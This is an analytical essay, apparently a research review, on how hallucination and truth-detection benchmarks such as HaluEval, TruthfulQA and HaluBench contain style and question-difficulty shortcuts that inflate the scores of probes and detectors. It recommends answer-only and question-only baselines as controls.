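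Their method, which works for any benchmark, is to remove a part of the input that the task supposedly requires and measure the remaining accuracy. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, applied it to multiple-choice tests by giving language models the options without the question. For a truth detector, the equivalent is an answer-only baseline, which is given the answer without the question.

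### How ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions with short right answers from the HotpotQA dataset. They gave ChatGPT each question, its right answer and a background passage, and asked for a plausible wrong answer. The instructions described four ways to go wrong: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, and drawing a conclusion that the passage doesn't support. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers per question, under two versions of the instructions, and then chose the more plausible one.

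One example in the instructions paired the right answer "U.S. Highway 60" with the wrong answer "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT also produced some well-matched pairs, such as "Conservative" and "Labour Party" for a question about a man's political party. But the instructions allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, and ChatGPT often exceeded that limit. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that right answers average 2.3 words and wrong ones 11.2. The final selection step could do little about this because ChatGPT had written both candidates.

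Namjoo and colleagues measured the effect with a classifier that uses six features of an answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average token length, and how often it repeats words. The classifier uses neither the question nor any information about the world. It reaches an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering pairs.

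Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, found another sign of the same problem when they measured how much each answer overlaps with its source text. More overlap should suggest that an answer is faithful to the source, but in HaluEval, answers with more overlap were more likely to be false. One overlap measure reached an AUROC of 0.817 when high overlap was treated as a sign of a false answer. This is probably because the false answers tend to be full sentences, which share more words with a passage than two-word answers do. The result does not extend to the whole benchmark, since all five of their methods were close to chance on HaluEval's summaries.

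The shortcut matters much more for a trained detector than for a model not trained on the test. Li, Cheng and colleagues showed models one answer, chosen at random from each pair, and asked whether it contained a hallucination. ChatGPT was right 62.59% of the time, and Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, 60.34%. Both would have scored far higher by calling long answers false. Alpaca, another 7-billion-parameter model, scored 6.68%, so far below chance that most of its replies were presumably unusable.

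### How TruthfulQA got its true and false answers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test whether language models repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently got right. They kept the remaining 437 questions and added 380 more that they did not test on the model. They also wrote the reference answers themselves, several true and several false for each question.

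One question is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. GPT-3 replied that it can help, while a true reference answer begins with "No" and says coughing is ineffective. Questions based on a misconception often invite a false belief that a truthful person has to deny. According to the *Judging by the Cover* project page, 25% of the true answers in a later two-option version open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Using only an opening negation to predict that an answer is true therefore gives an AUROC of ½ + (0.25 − 0.06)/2, or about 0.60.

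Lin and colleagues checked whether odd question wording caused the models' errors. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these controls but worse on the original questions, so wording is unlikely to be the main cause. The controls don't address the style of the reference answers.

That style has little influence on the main test, in which a model writes its own answer and a person grades it, but it matters more in the multiple-choice version. Lin and colleagues computed the probability of each reference answer separately, so the model never saw the options together. Other researchers later showed models all the options at once and asked them to pick one.

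### Turner's two heuristics and the two-option version

Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) estimated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. It uses two rules. The first eliminates any option that implies another one. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" cannot be the only right answer if "water can be turned into wine" is also an option. The second picks the odd one out, because the wrong options are often variations on the same misconception. The estimate assumes that the rules are applied perfectly. When a Gemini model applied them, accuracy was 66.6%, compared with about 22% for random guessing.

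*New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a response from the benchmark's own team, introduced a two-option version in the same month. Each question now has one true and one false answer. The team chose each false answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, match the true answer in format and length. The team also argued that past scores are probably valid, because capable models would have scored higher on the old version if the extra options had helped them, but nearly all scored higher on the new one.

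This comparison is a weak test. A model that doesn't know the answer gets 50% on the new version by guessing between the two options, so it would do better on the old version only if its heuristics worked there more than half the time. If they worked 40% of the time, about twice as often as guessing on the old version, the model would still score higher on the new one.

The new version removes both of Turner's tricks, since with two options there is no odd one out, but the answers still differ in style. On its 790 pairs, a classifier using Namjoo and colleagues' six features reaches an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9%. They kept both answers to a question on the same side of every split, so the classifier was never tested on one answer after training on the other. Without the two negation features, the AUROC falls to 0.592, so most of the signal comes from true answers that deny something.

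### PARALLAX: comparing detectors with a text baseline

Many papers that propose detectors report results on these benchmarks. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tried to find out how much of the reported success comes from style. They ran 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on eleven other models with between 3.8 and 72 billion parameters. They also tested a baseline, TxTemb, that uses only the text of the answers. These are some of the AUROC values for Llama-3.3-70B:

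| Method | HaluEval | Legal questions | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Probe on the last token (SAPLMA) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Probe on changes between layers (DRIFT) | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe on changes across the answer | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

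On the sixth dataset, RAGTruth, most methods were close to chance.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu rightly argue that if a method that reads only the text does as well as a probe, the probe's score is no evidence that hidden states contain information about truth. They therefore discount any result that doesn't beat the text-only baseline by at least 0.05. When they repeated the HaluEval test with the model's own answers, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Style may not explain the whole drop, because a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than ChatGPT's deliberate ones. The drop is still good evidence that a HaluEval score poorly predicts performance on a model's own answers.

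The published formula for the baseline can't have produced the published numbers. It represents the true and false answers to a question as word counts, with more weight on rare words, and computes the cosine similarity between them. This gives one number per pair, but a detector needs a separate score for each answer. If both answers receive the pair's number, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 on a complete set of pairs. Suppose the similarity is 0.3 for one question and 0.8 for another. The true answers then score 0.3 and 0.8, and so do the false ones. Comparing each true answer with each false one gives one win, one loss and two ties, which average 0.5 when a tie counts as half a win.

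Hussain and Kantarcioglu must have computed something else. Comparing each answer with the true reference doesn't fit either, because every true answer would match itself perfectly and the baseline would score almost 1 on TruthfulQA. A classifier trained on the words of each answer could plausibly give results like theirs. The general finding doesn't depend on which method they used, since Namjoo and colleagues independently measured a very strong style signal in HaluEval (0.973) and weaker ones in MedHallu (0.821) and TruthfulQA (0.715). The 0.89 on legal questions has no such independent support.

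Hussain and Kantarcioglu also attribute the problem to benchmarks that put the true and false answers in the same prompt. HaluEval's own test doesn't do this, and neither did the original multiple-choice scoring for TruthfulQA. A detector given only one answer at a time can still use its style, such as its length or whether it begins with "No".

### Shared questions and recycled answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu split each dataset at random into 80% training and 20% test data, with the same mix of labels in both. They don't mention keeping the two answers to a question together. Their TruthfulQA set has 1,634 answers, two for each of the 817 questions. If the pairs weren't kept together, then for about 80% of the test answers, the other answer to the same question would be in the training data.

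This overlap doesn't necessarily inflate the scores. The partner always has the opposite label, so a probe that memorised the question would tend to get the test answer wrong. The net effect is hard to predict, which is a good reason to split the data so that no question appears in both the training and test sets.

HaluBench, the main basis for the study's favourable verdict on DRIFT and SAPLMA, has a more serious problem. Namjoo and colleagues report that 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples are copied word for word from HaluEval's question-answering part, with the original labels, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench as a set of freely generated answers without HaluEval's flaws. On the copied examples, the six style features reach an AUROC of 0.971.

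With equal numbers of true and false answers, a style detector that did this well on the copied examples would have an AUROC of about 0.71 on all of HaluBench, even if it guessed at random in every comparison involving an example that wasn't copied. The text baseline scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the study's main table, but about 0.50 on freely generated data in one of its figures.

Other descriptions of HaluBench fit this account. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) reports that removing answers with fewer than three tokens left 9,616 of roughly 15,000, so more than a third are as short as HaluEval's typical right answers. HaluBench isn't a closed-book test either, because its entries include a context passage. Patronus AI, the company behind HaluBench, also developed Lynx, a model that judges whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document, according to the prompt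 reproduced in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025). An answer could therefore pass by agreeing with a document that is wrong.

The recycled examples could also explain why DRIFT did well on HaluBench after being trained on HaluEval. Its AUROC of 0.725 was the best that Hussain and Kantarcioglu found when training on one dataset and testing on another. They attribute this to the two datasets sharing a format, although elsewhere they classify the formats as different.

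Some of the study's numbers also conflict. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results but 0.89 in the appendix on verifying high scores. A method based on deliberately corrupted answers scores 0.54 on HaluEval in the main results and 0.97 in that appendix.

### Small models' probes against the style baseline

The most useful part of PARALLAX for small models is its TruthfulQA results for five models with up to 8 billion parameters. DRIFT-concat is a simpler version of DRIFT that uses the hidden states from several layers directly rather than the differences between them.

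| Model | DRIFT | SAPLMA | DRIFT-concat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.654 | 0.703 | 0.694 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.590 | 0.634 | 0.649 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.629 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.628 | 0.656 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.675 | 0.671 | 0.744 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu correctly conclude that these probes consistently beat chance, but chance is too weak a baseline. Only one of the 15 values is higher than the 0.715 that Namjoo and colleagues got from six style features, and ten are below PARALLAX's own text baseline of 0.69. The comparison with 0.715 is approximate, because that figure comes from the revised pairs and a different kind of split. Still, these results give almost no reason to think that the probes detect anything in a small model that counting negations and words would miss.

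The 70-billion-parameter model's results are only slightly better. DRIFT's 0.73 is 0.04 above PARALLAX's text baseline, which is less than the required margin of 0.05. SAPLMA's 0.75 barely exceeds that margin.

### Answer-only is not the same as style-only

An answer-only baseline can also use a language model instead of a short list of features. Magata and Shimomura did this in their 2026 ICML contribution, *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search system provides. A probe that detects unsupported answers should need to compare the answer with the documents. Magata and Shimomura trained probes on a model's internal states when the model read the answer alone, the question and answer, or the documents, question and answer.

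When Gemini-2.5-flash had written the false answers, the probe did nearly as well with only the answer as with the full input. On PHANTOM, a set of financial questions about long documents, a probe with the full input had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.97. A random detector's AUPRC equals the share of positive cases in the data, and the answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the improvement over that level. If half the cases were positive, the AUPRC with only the answer would be about 0.88.

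The signal was much weaker on TruthfulQA, where adding the question gave a modest but consistent improvement. Magata and Shimomura also shuffled the labels and replaced the answers with hashes (meaningless codes). They concluded that the signal comes from the natural wording of the answers rather than from a simple leak in their procedure.

An answer's wording includes content as well as style, and the difference matters for TruthfulQA. "U.S. Highway 60" is neither true nor false without its question, so an answer-only detector that succeeds on such answers is probably using a shortcut. But "Coughing can help stop a heart attack" is false whatever the question, so a model that rejects it without seeing the question may be using medical knowledge, which the benchmark is meant to test.

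Namjoo and colleagues cite work by Chandak and colleagues, who trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B to choose between TruthfulQA's two options without seeing the question, and it got 83% right. The six style features alone give 68.9%, and it is unclear whether the remaining 14 points come from knowledge, subtler differences in style, or both.

Namjoo and colleagues used a more informative test, with 131 questions in which the usual cues point the wrong way. The false answer opens with a negation, hedges or runs longer, while the true answer is a plain assertion. A classifier that relies on knowledge should still do well, and one that relies on style should do worse than chance. They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA and on a cleaned version of it. According to the project page, small language models had the following accuracy on the reversed questions:

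| Classifier | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on the 476 cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |

The result for Llama-3.2-3B is strong evidence of a shortcut, because a model that was guessing would score about 50%. Training on TruthfulQA evidently taught it to prefer answers that look true, even when they are false. After the data was cleaned, its score returned to roughly 50%, and the other two models rose above 50%. Cleaning significantly improved five of the nine types of classifier and made no measurable difference on a separate set of ordinary questions.

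To clean the data, Namjoo and colleagues score each pair by how closely its style differences match the overall pattern in the dataset. They remove the highest-scoring pair, refit the classifier, and repeat until its AUROC is at most 0.53. Finally, they restore any removed pair that doesn't raise the AUROC above that limit. The classifier's AUROC on the 476 remaining pairs is 0.528.

This value is low, but it comes from the same six features used to choose which pairs to remove, so other style differences may remain. The procedure also tends to remove questions whose true answer is a denial, and denying a popular belief is a large part of what TruthfulQA tests. Cleaning may therefore change the subject matter as well as the style.

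### What a small model's TruthfulQA score can still show

The safest use of TruthfulQA is the one its authors intended, in which a model writes its own answers and people grade them. Even then, the percentage of true answers says little about a small model's knowledge, because Lin and colleagues count "I have no comment" as true. Their results show how misleading this can be:

| Model | True | Informative | Both |
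|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, 60 million parameters | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion | 54.0% | 64.5% | 19.1% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, default prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

The tiny UnifiedQA model is as truthful as GPT-3 with its best prompt, but only 8% of its answers are both true and informative, compared with 21.4% for GPT-3. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror reflects light, which is true but doesn't answer the question. The largest model said you would have seven years of bad luck. The smallest model may have avoided this superstition only because it had not learned it.

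The column for answers that are both true and informative is therefore the one to use for small models. It shows how often a model gives a useful true answer to a question that invites a misconception. It doesn't estimate the model's general knowledge, because Lin and colleagues chose questions that invite misconceptions and used GPT-3's errors to select more than half of them.

A low score also has more than one possible cause. According to the write-up of the two-option version, the benchmark depends on both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which a model can acquire in training after it has learned to predict text. A small model may repeat a myth because it has never encountered the correction or because the myth is the more likely continuation. Asking for the same fact in a question that doesn't suggest the myth would help distinguish these cases. Comparing two versions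 of one model with the same prompt can also show whether further training reduced the number of myths it repeats, provided that its answers did not become less informative.

The two-option score is easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Namjoo and colleagues' project page reports that 14 open models rank in nearly the same order on the cleaned pairs as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.915. This suggests that style doesn't strongly affect the ranking, but the scores themselves could still reflect style, because a preference shared by all the models would raise every score without changing the order. The cleaned pairs also make up 60% of the full set, so some agreement is inevitable.

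With 790 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. To test whether a model's score depends on style, a researcher can compare its accuracy on pairs where the true answer contains more negations with its accuracy on pairs where the false answer does. Much higher accuracy on the first group would suggest that the model favours denials, although the two groups could also differ in difficulty.

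## Predicting mistakes from the question alone

Researchers can train a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether a model will answer correctly. The classifier can do well without any information about what the model has stored, because some questions are hard for nearly every model and the text often shows which ones. Exam researchers also predict question difficulty. According to *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026), they first used hand-designed linguistic features and later neural networks that process the whole text.

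Language models probably fail on many of the same questions because they learn from the same sources. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compared language models with human players on Japanese quiz questions. The models' accuracy fell sharply when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while the humans' accuracy hardly changed.

### How much of a detector's score comes from the question

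Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, estimate how much of a detector's success is possible without access to the model. They study detectors that predict mistakes before the model writes anything, using the hidden state at the position where the answer will begin. That state contains question-side information, such as the topic and type of question, and model-side information, such as whether the model has stored the fact.

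To separate the two, Seo and colleagues ask LLaMA-3-8B every question in a dataset and label its answers right or wrong. They train a small neural network to predict these labels from LLaMA's hidden states. They also give the questions to sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and train a second network of the same design to predict LLaMA's labels from sBERT's output. The second network's score is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). Subtracting it from the first network's score gives their estimate of the model-side contribution. The method assumes that sBERT captures the topic and type of a question about as well as LLaMA does, but stores too few facts to reveal which facts LLaMA has stored.

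AQE, measured as an AUROC, was 0.83 on ParaRel, 0.70 on HotpotQA, and between 0.67 and 0.69 on Mintaka, HaluEval, SimpleQuestions and Explain. Explain asks for a description of an entity, while the others ask for short answers. Seo and colleagues also made cleaner versions of four datasets by removing question types that are easy to guess, by training on some subject areas and testing on others, or both. The last column below shows results for a detector that uses only the model's confidence when it is told to answer in one word.

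| Dataset and version | Question only (AQE) | Hidden-state probe | Difference | One-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 | 0.731 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 | 0.777 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 | 0.738 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 0.721 |
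| Mintaka, no yes/no or numerical questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 | 0.720 |
| Mintaka, same filter and new subject areas | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 | 0.755 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 0.629 |
| Explain, new subject areas | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 | 0.623 |

Seo and colleagues print different gaps for the original versions of HotpotQA (0.122) and Mintaka (0.085), apparently because they subtracted HaluEval's figures by mistake.

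On the original datasets, a classifier that sees only the question and has no access to LLaMA achieves more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. The share is 84% on ParaRel, where the probe's advantage is 0.388, and between 56% and 66% on the other three datasets. The problem also affects larger models, since AQE for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA ranges from 0.64 to 0.86 on the same four datasets.

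The accuracy figures are less striking. Seo and colleagues compare the classifier's accuracy with the share of questions LLaMA got right, but the proper baseline is always predicting the more common label. On ParaRel, the classifier is right 73.3% of the time, compared with 54.3% for that baseline. On Explain, it is right 65.7% of the time, below the 68.4% from always predicting an error.

On HotpotQA, most of the question-side signal comes from one type of question. Comparison questions are yes-or-no questions or offer two options, so even a guess is often right. Without them, AQE falls to 0.55. On ParaRel, LLaMA's accuracy varies widely between subject areas, partly because of the grading. The dataset lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, so a model that answers "mathematics" gets no credit. A detector trained on such labels can learn that models usually get questions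 about fields of work wrong, which would stop being true if someone corrected the answer key.

The probe's AUROC falls by 0.185 on ParaRel and 0.161 on Explain when the test questions come from new subject areas. The one-word confidence score, which averages the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, falls much less and beats the probe on the new areas of ParaRel and Mintaka. The results fit Seo and colleagues' explanation that a single number has little room for information about the topic. They also conclude that probes use more model-side information when the shortcuts are weaker. The differences support this clearly for ParaRel and HotpotQA and only slightly for Mintaka, but on Explain the difference shrinks by more than half.

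Even the large differences are hard to interpret. The sBERT-based classifier also has to transfer to new subject areas, so its low score there may only mean that the patterns it learned were specific to the old areas, not that the questions contain little information about difficulty. A subject's fame, for example, predicts errors in any area, and LLaMA's hidden states probably represent fame better than sBERT does. Subtracting one score from the other would count that advantage as knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, in which the classifier predicts one language model's errors from another's hidden states.

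The subtraction can also err in the other direction, because AQE always adds the question first. When the question and the model's hidden states both predict an error, AQE attributes the shared prediction entirely to the question. Seo and colleagues call AQE Shapley-based, but a Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The result of the subtraction is therefore a useful test of what the hidden states add to one particular question-only classifier, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge they contain.

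### Fifteen relations and subjects that don't exist

With real questions, it is hard to separate the effect of the relation from the effect of what a model has learned about the subject. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, removed the second factor by asking about invented subjects. Their benchmark, SyntHal, has 15 relations with one template each, such as "What country is ___ in?" and "Who is the CEO of ___?", and 200 invented subjects per relation. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real namesakes for only five of the 3,000 prompts. The correct response is therefore to decline, and any specific answer counts as a hallucination, as when one model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States.

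Hallucination rates, averaged over the 15 relations, depended heavily on the instructions:

| Model | Told to answer in a short phrase | No system prompt | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

With the short-phrase instruction, the rates also differed greatly between relations, and Lu and colleagues could predict the differences from a property they call linearity. For each relation, they took real facts and fitted one formula that multiplies the model's representation of the subject by a matrix and adds a vector. They then measured how much the formula increased the cosine similarity between the subject's representation and that of the right answer, on facts they had not used for fitting. The increase was 0.62 for a company's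 CEO, 0.92 for a star's constellation and 0.94 for a landmark's country.

Across relations, the correlation between linearity and hallucination rate was 0.66 for Gemma, 0.58 for Llama, 0.84 for Mistral and 0.60 for Qwen. The slope in the pooled regressions is about 1.5, so moving from the CEO relation to the country relation is associated with a hallucination rate roughly 48 percentage points higher. For a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model, the correlation was 0.58.

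Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation gives the model an easy way to produce a plausible answer for any subject, including one it has never encountered, but they say they haven't shown this to be the cause. The number of possible answers could explain much of the pattern, because there are few constellations and very many possible CEO names. Once they controlled for the effective number of answers, adding linearity raised the variance explained only from 61.4% to 64.6%, and its effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). It remained significant under five other sets of controls.

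The relation a question asks about is an easy shortcut for a classifier that predicts false answers. With one template per relation, a question's opening words identify the relation, so the classifier can learn that "What country is" tends to produce a false answer and "Who is the CEO of" a refusal. If two relations had equally many questions and hallucination rates of 90% and 30%, knowing the relation alone would give an AUROC of 0.81 for telling false answers from refusals.

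The same cue can predict the opposite for real subjects. When Lu and colleagues tested real facts and left out refusals, the models were more accurate on the more linear relations. A detector trained on real landmarks could therefore learn that answers about countries are usually right. It would then fail on unknown subjects, where the developer most needs a warning, for example by accepting "United States" for Tedoso Hall.

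### Two answers to the same question

The best counterargument is that some detectors still work when difficulty is held constant. When a model answers the same question several times and is right only sometimes, a question-only classifier gives every answer the same score. Its AUROC within that question is therefore exactly 0.5, so a detector that does better must be using something other than the question.

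Ordinary AUROC values hardly test whether a measure can separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks, found that 99.05% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer came from different questions. The logit gap, a measure of the model's certainty, ranked 80.1% of those pairs correctly but only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. Because so few pairs came from the same question, the pooled AUROC was still 0.799.

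*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports both kinds of comparison in detail, but for a logic task rather than closed-book recall. Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token, is given facts and rules and must classify a statement as true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per question and trained a linear probe on the hidden states up to the 48th token of each answer, before the conclusion appeared.

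Across questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same tokens. But using only the number of reasoning steps a question needs and the length of its prompt gave 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions from the two hardest levels. On these, the probe scored 0.683, and a baseline with token probabilities and six features of the question scored 0.681. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the hidden states may have added nothing across questions.

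The probe clearly beat that baseline at telling right from wrong answers to the same question, a result that question difficulty can't explain. It scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. When Kirin scored all 237 available pairs, using probes that had not been trained on the question in each pair, the figure was 71%.

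A simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens also ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, so the signal was not specific to the hidden states. Timing may explain much of what both methods detect. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the conclusion came earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. Kirin ran this timing check after seeing the main result, so it needs confirmation.

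The finding also didn't clearly extend to other settings. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 57% of 102 pairs on a closely related version of Ouro. Both uncertainty intervals include 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

Other detectors do well within questions without using hidden states. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a scorer for models whose internals are unavailable, with a within-question AUROC of 0.726. Most of its signal remained when the researchers blanked out the question, so it relied mainly on the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) likewise found that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes in the usual setting, where a model writes its own answers. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but the answers can still differ in style and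 content, so a within-question test still needs a text-only baseline.

For closed-book facts, the test has two further limits. It only includes questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, which leaves out the many confident errors that Huang and colleagues found to be stable under repeated sampling. It also cannot evaluate detectors like those of Seo and colleagues, which make their prediction before the answer begins. The hidden state at that point is the same for every sample, so these detectors always score 0.5, however much they reveal about the model's knowledge.

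An alternative is to compare different questions of similar difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) defines difficulty as the share of three other models that solved the question, and compares only attempts at questions with the same share. The confidence that models stated in words had an average AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models, and the paper's own method reached 0.79. These results are good evidence of a signal beyond difficulty, although the scale has only four levels. Two questions that all three other models failed can still differ greatly in difficulty, and the text of the questions may show which is harder.

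### Question-anchored and answer-anchored signals

A probe that reads a finished answer can use the question, the answer or the fit between them. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tried to separate these sources in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They trained probes to predict whether the models' own answers were correct. Then they stopped later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They called the signal question-anchored if the prediction changed and answer-anchored if it stayed the same.

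This rule sorts cases by how the probe responds, so it would produce two groups from almost any data. Luo and colleagues therefore ran other tests. In one, they took right answers and replaced the key words with those of another question. The probe's prediction flipped much more often in question-anchored cases. In another, they ran the models on the answers alone. The probe's output changed substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

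Question-anchored cases had higher accuracy and more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on the question when the model has the fact, and on patterns in the answer when it doesn't. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, in which the probe outputs "false" by default whenever it gets no information from the question. Blocking the question would then change its "true" outputs to "false" and leave its "false" outputs unchanged. The question-anchored group would consist mostly of answers the probe had initially labeled "true", which would tend to be right and about well-known subjects. Comparing only cases with the same initial label would test this explanation.

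A question-anchored signal also differs from Seo and colleagues' question-side information. Blocking the key words stops the probe both from recognising a hard question, which is a shortcut, and from checking whether the answer fits the question, which may require knowledge. An answer-anchored signal is just as ambiguous because it can reflect either style or knowledge, as can the score of any answer-only baseline.

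The distinction did help Luo and colleagues build better detectors. One of their methods adjusts the attention from answer to question according to the predicted type of signal. For Llama-3-8B, it raised AUROC from 0.887 to 0.940 on PopQA and from 0.702 to 0.791 on Natural Questions. Each score is calculated across different questions, so some of the gain could come from better estimates of question difficulty.

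### When difficulty is worth predicting

Difficulty is a legitimate signal for some purposes. A person who asks one question can better judge how likely the answer is to be wrong if they know that the model gets most questions of that kind wrong. A developer who sends hard questions to a larger model needs to identify them before the small model has written anything. For this reason, *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) estimates difficulty from the model's hidden states on the question alone. If sBERT predicts difficulty nearly as well as a probe, the developer can use whichever method takes less compute.

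Predicting mistakes from a question's topic is unreliable for exceptions. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak on history but knows a lot about Abraham Lincoln. A detector that relies on the topic would flag the model's correct answers about Lincoln along with its mistakes about everyone else.

The forecast can go out of date as well. Geva Pipek (2026), in *Position*, argues that most gains in factual accuracy have come from models storing more facts, rather than from models getting better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. If that is right, a new version of a model will correctly answer many questions that the old version got wrong, and a detector fitted to the old errors will keep flagging those questions until someone retrains it.

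Question difficulty confounds claims about what a model knows. Seo and colleagues make this criticism of SelfAware, a dataset meant to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. It labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model, so a classifier could get a perfect score from the question text alone. A researcher who claims that a probe detects stored knowledge should train question-only classifiers on the same split, as ConfabQA does with its four prompt baselines, and report how much the probe adds to the strongest of them.

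## Truth probes when the template changes

Many claims that hidden states reveal truth rest on an experiment in which the model answers no questions. Researchers collect true and false statements, run each one through a model, and record the hidden state at the last token. They train a probe on some of these states and report its accuracy on the rest. Because researchers choose the statements, they can write the true and false ones in the same form, which removes many of the style differences found in HaluEval. But a probe that works on one form of sentence may fail on another.

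### Early probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used this design to train SAPLMA, the last-token probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu later tested in PARALLAX. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes SAPLMA as a small neural network with three hidden layers. Azaria and Mitchell tried it on five layers of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, from the 16th to the last. They trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning the subject matter.

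However, a test on a held-out topic can still use the same sentence forms as the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann objected in 2023 that these probes fail on statements containing "not". A probe that detected truth should classify "The city of Paris is not in France" as false, but one that detected a close association between Paris and France would rate it as highly as "The city of Paris is in France".

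Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets that could separate truth from such features. Each dataset has a single topic and template, and some come with a negated version. For four of them, they measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it:

| Statements | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 0.85 | −0.63 |
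| A Spanish word has an English meaning | 0.95 | −0.89 |

A detector that rated probable text as true would do well in the first column and worse than chance in the second. Marks and Tegmark confirmed this with probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text. They also found that adding negated city statements to the training data helped, mainly on negated statements about Spanish words.

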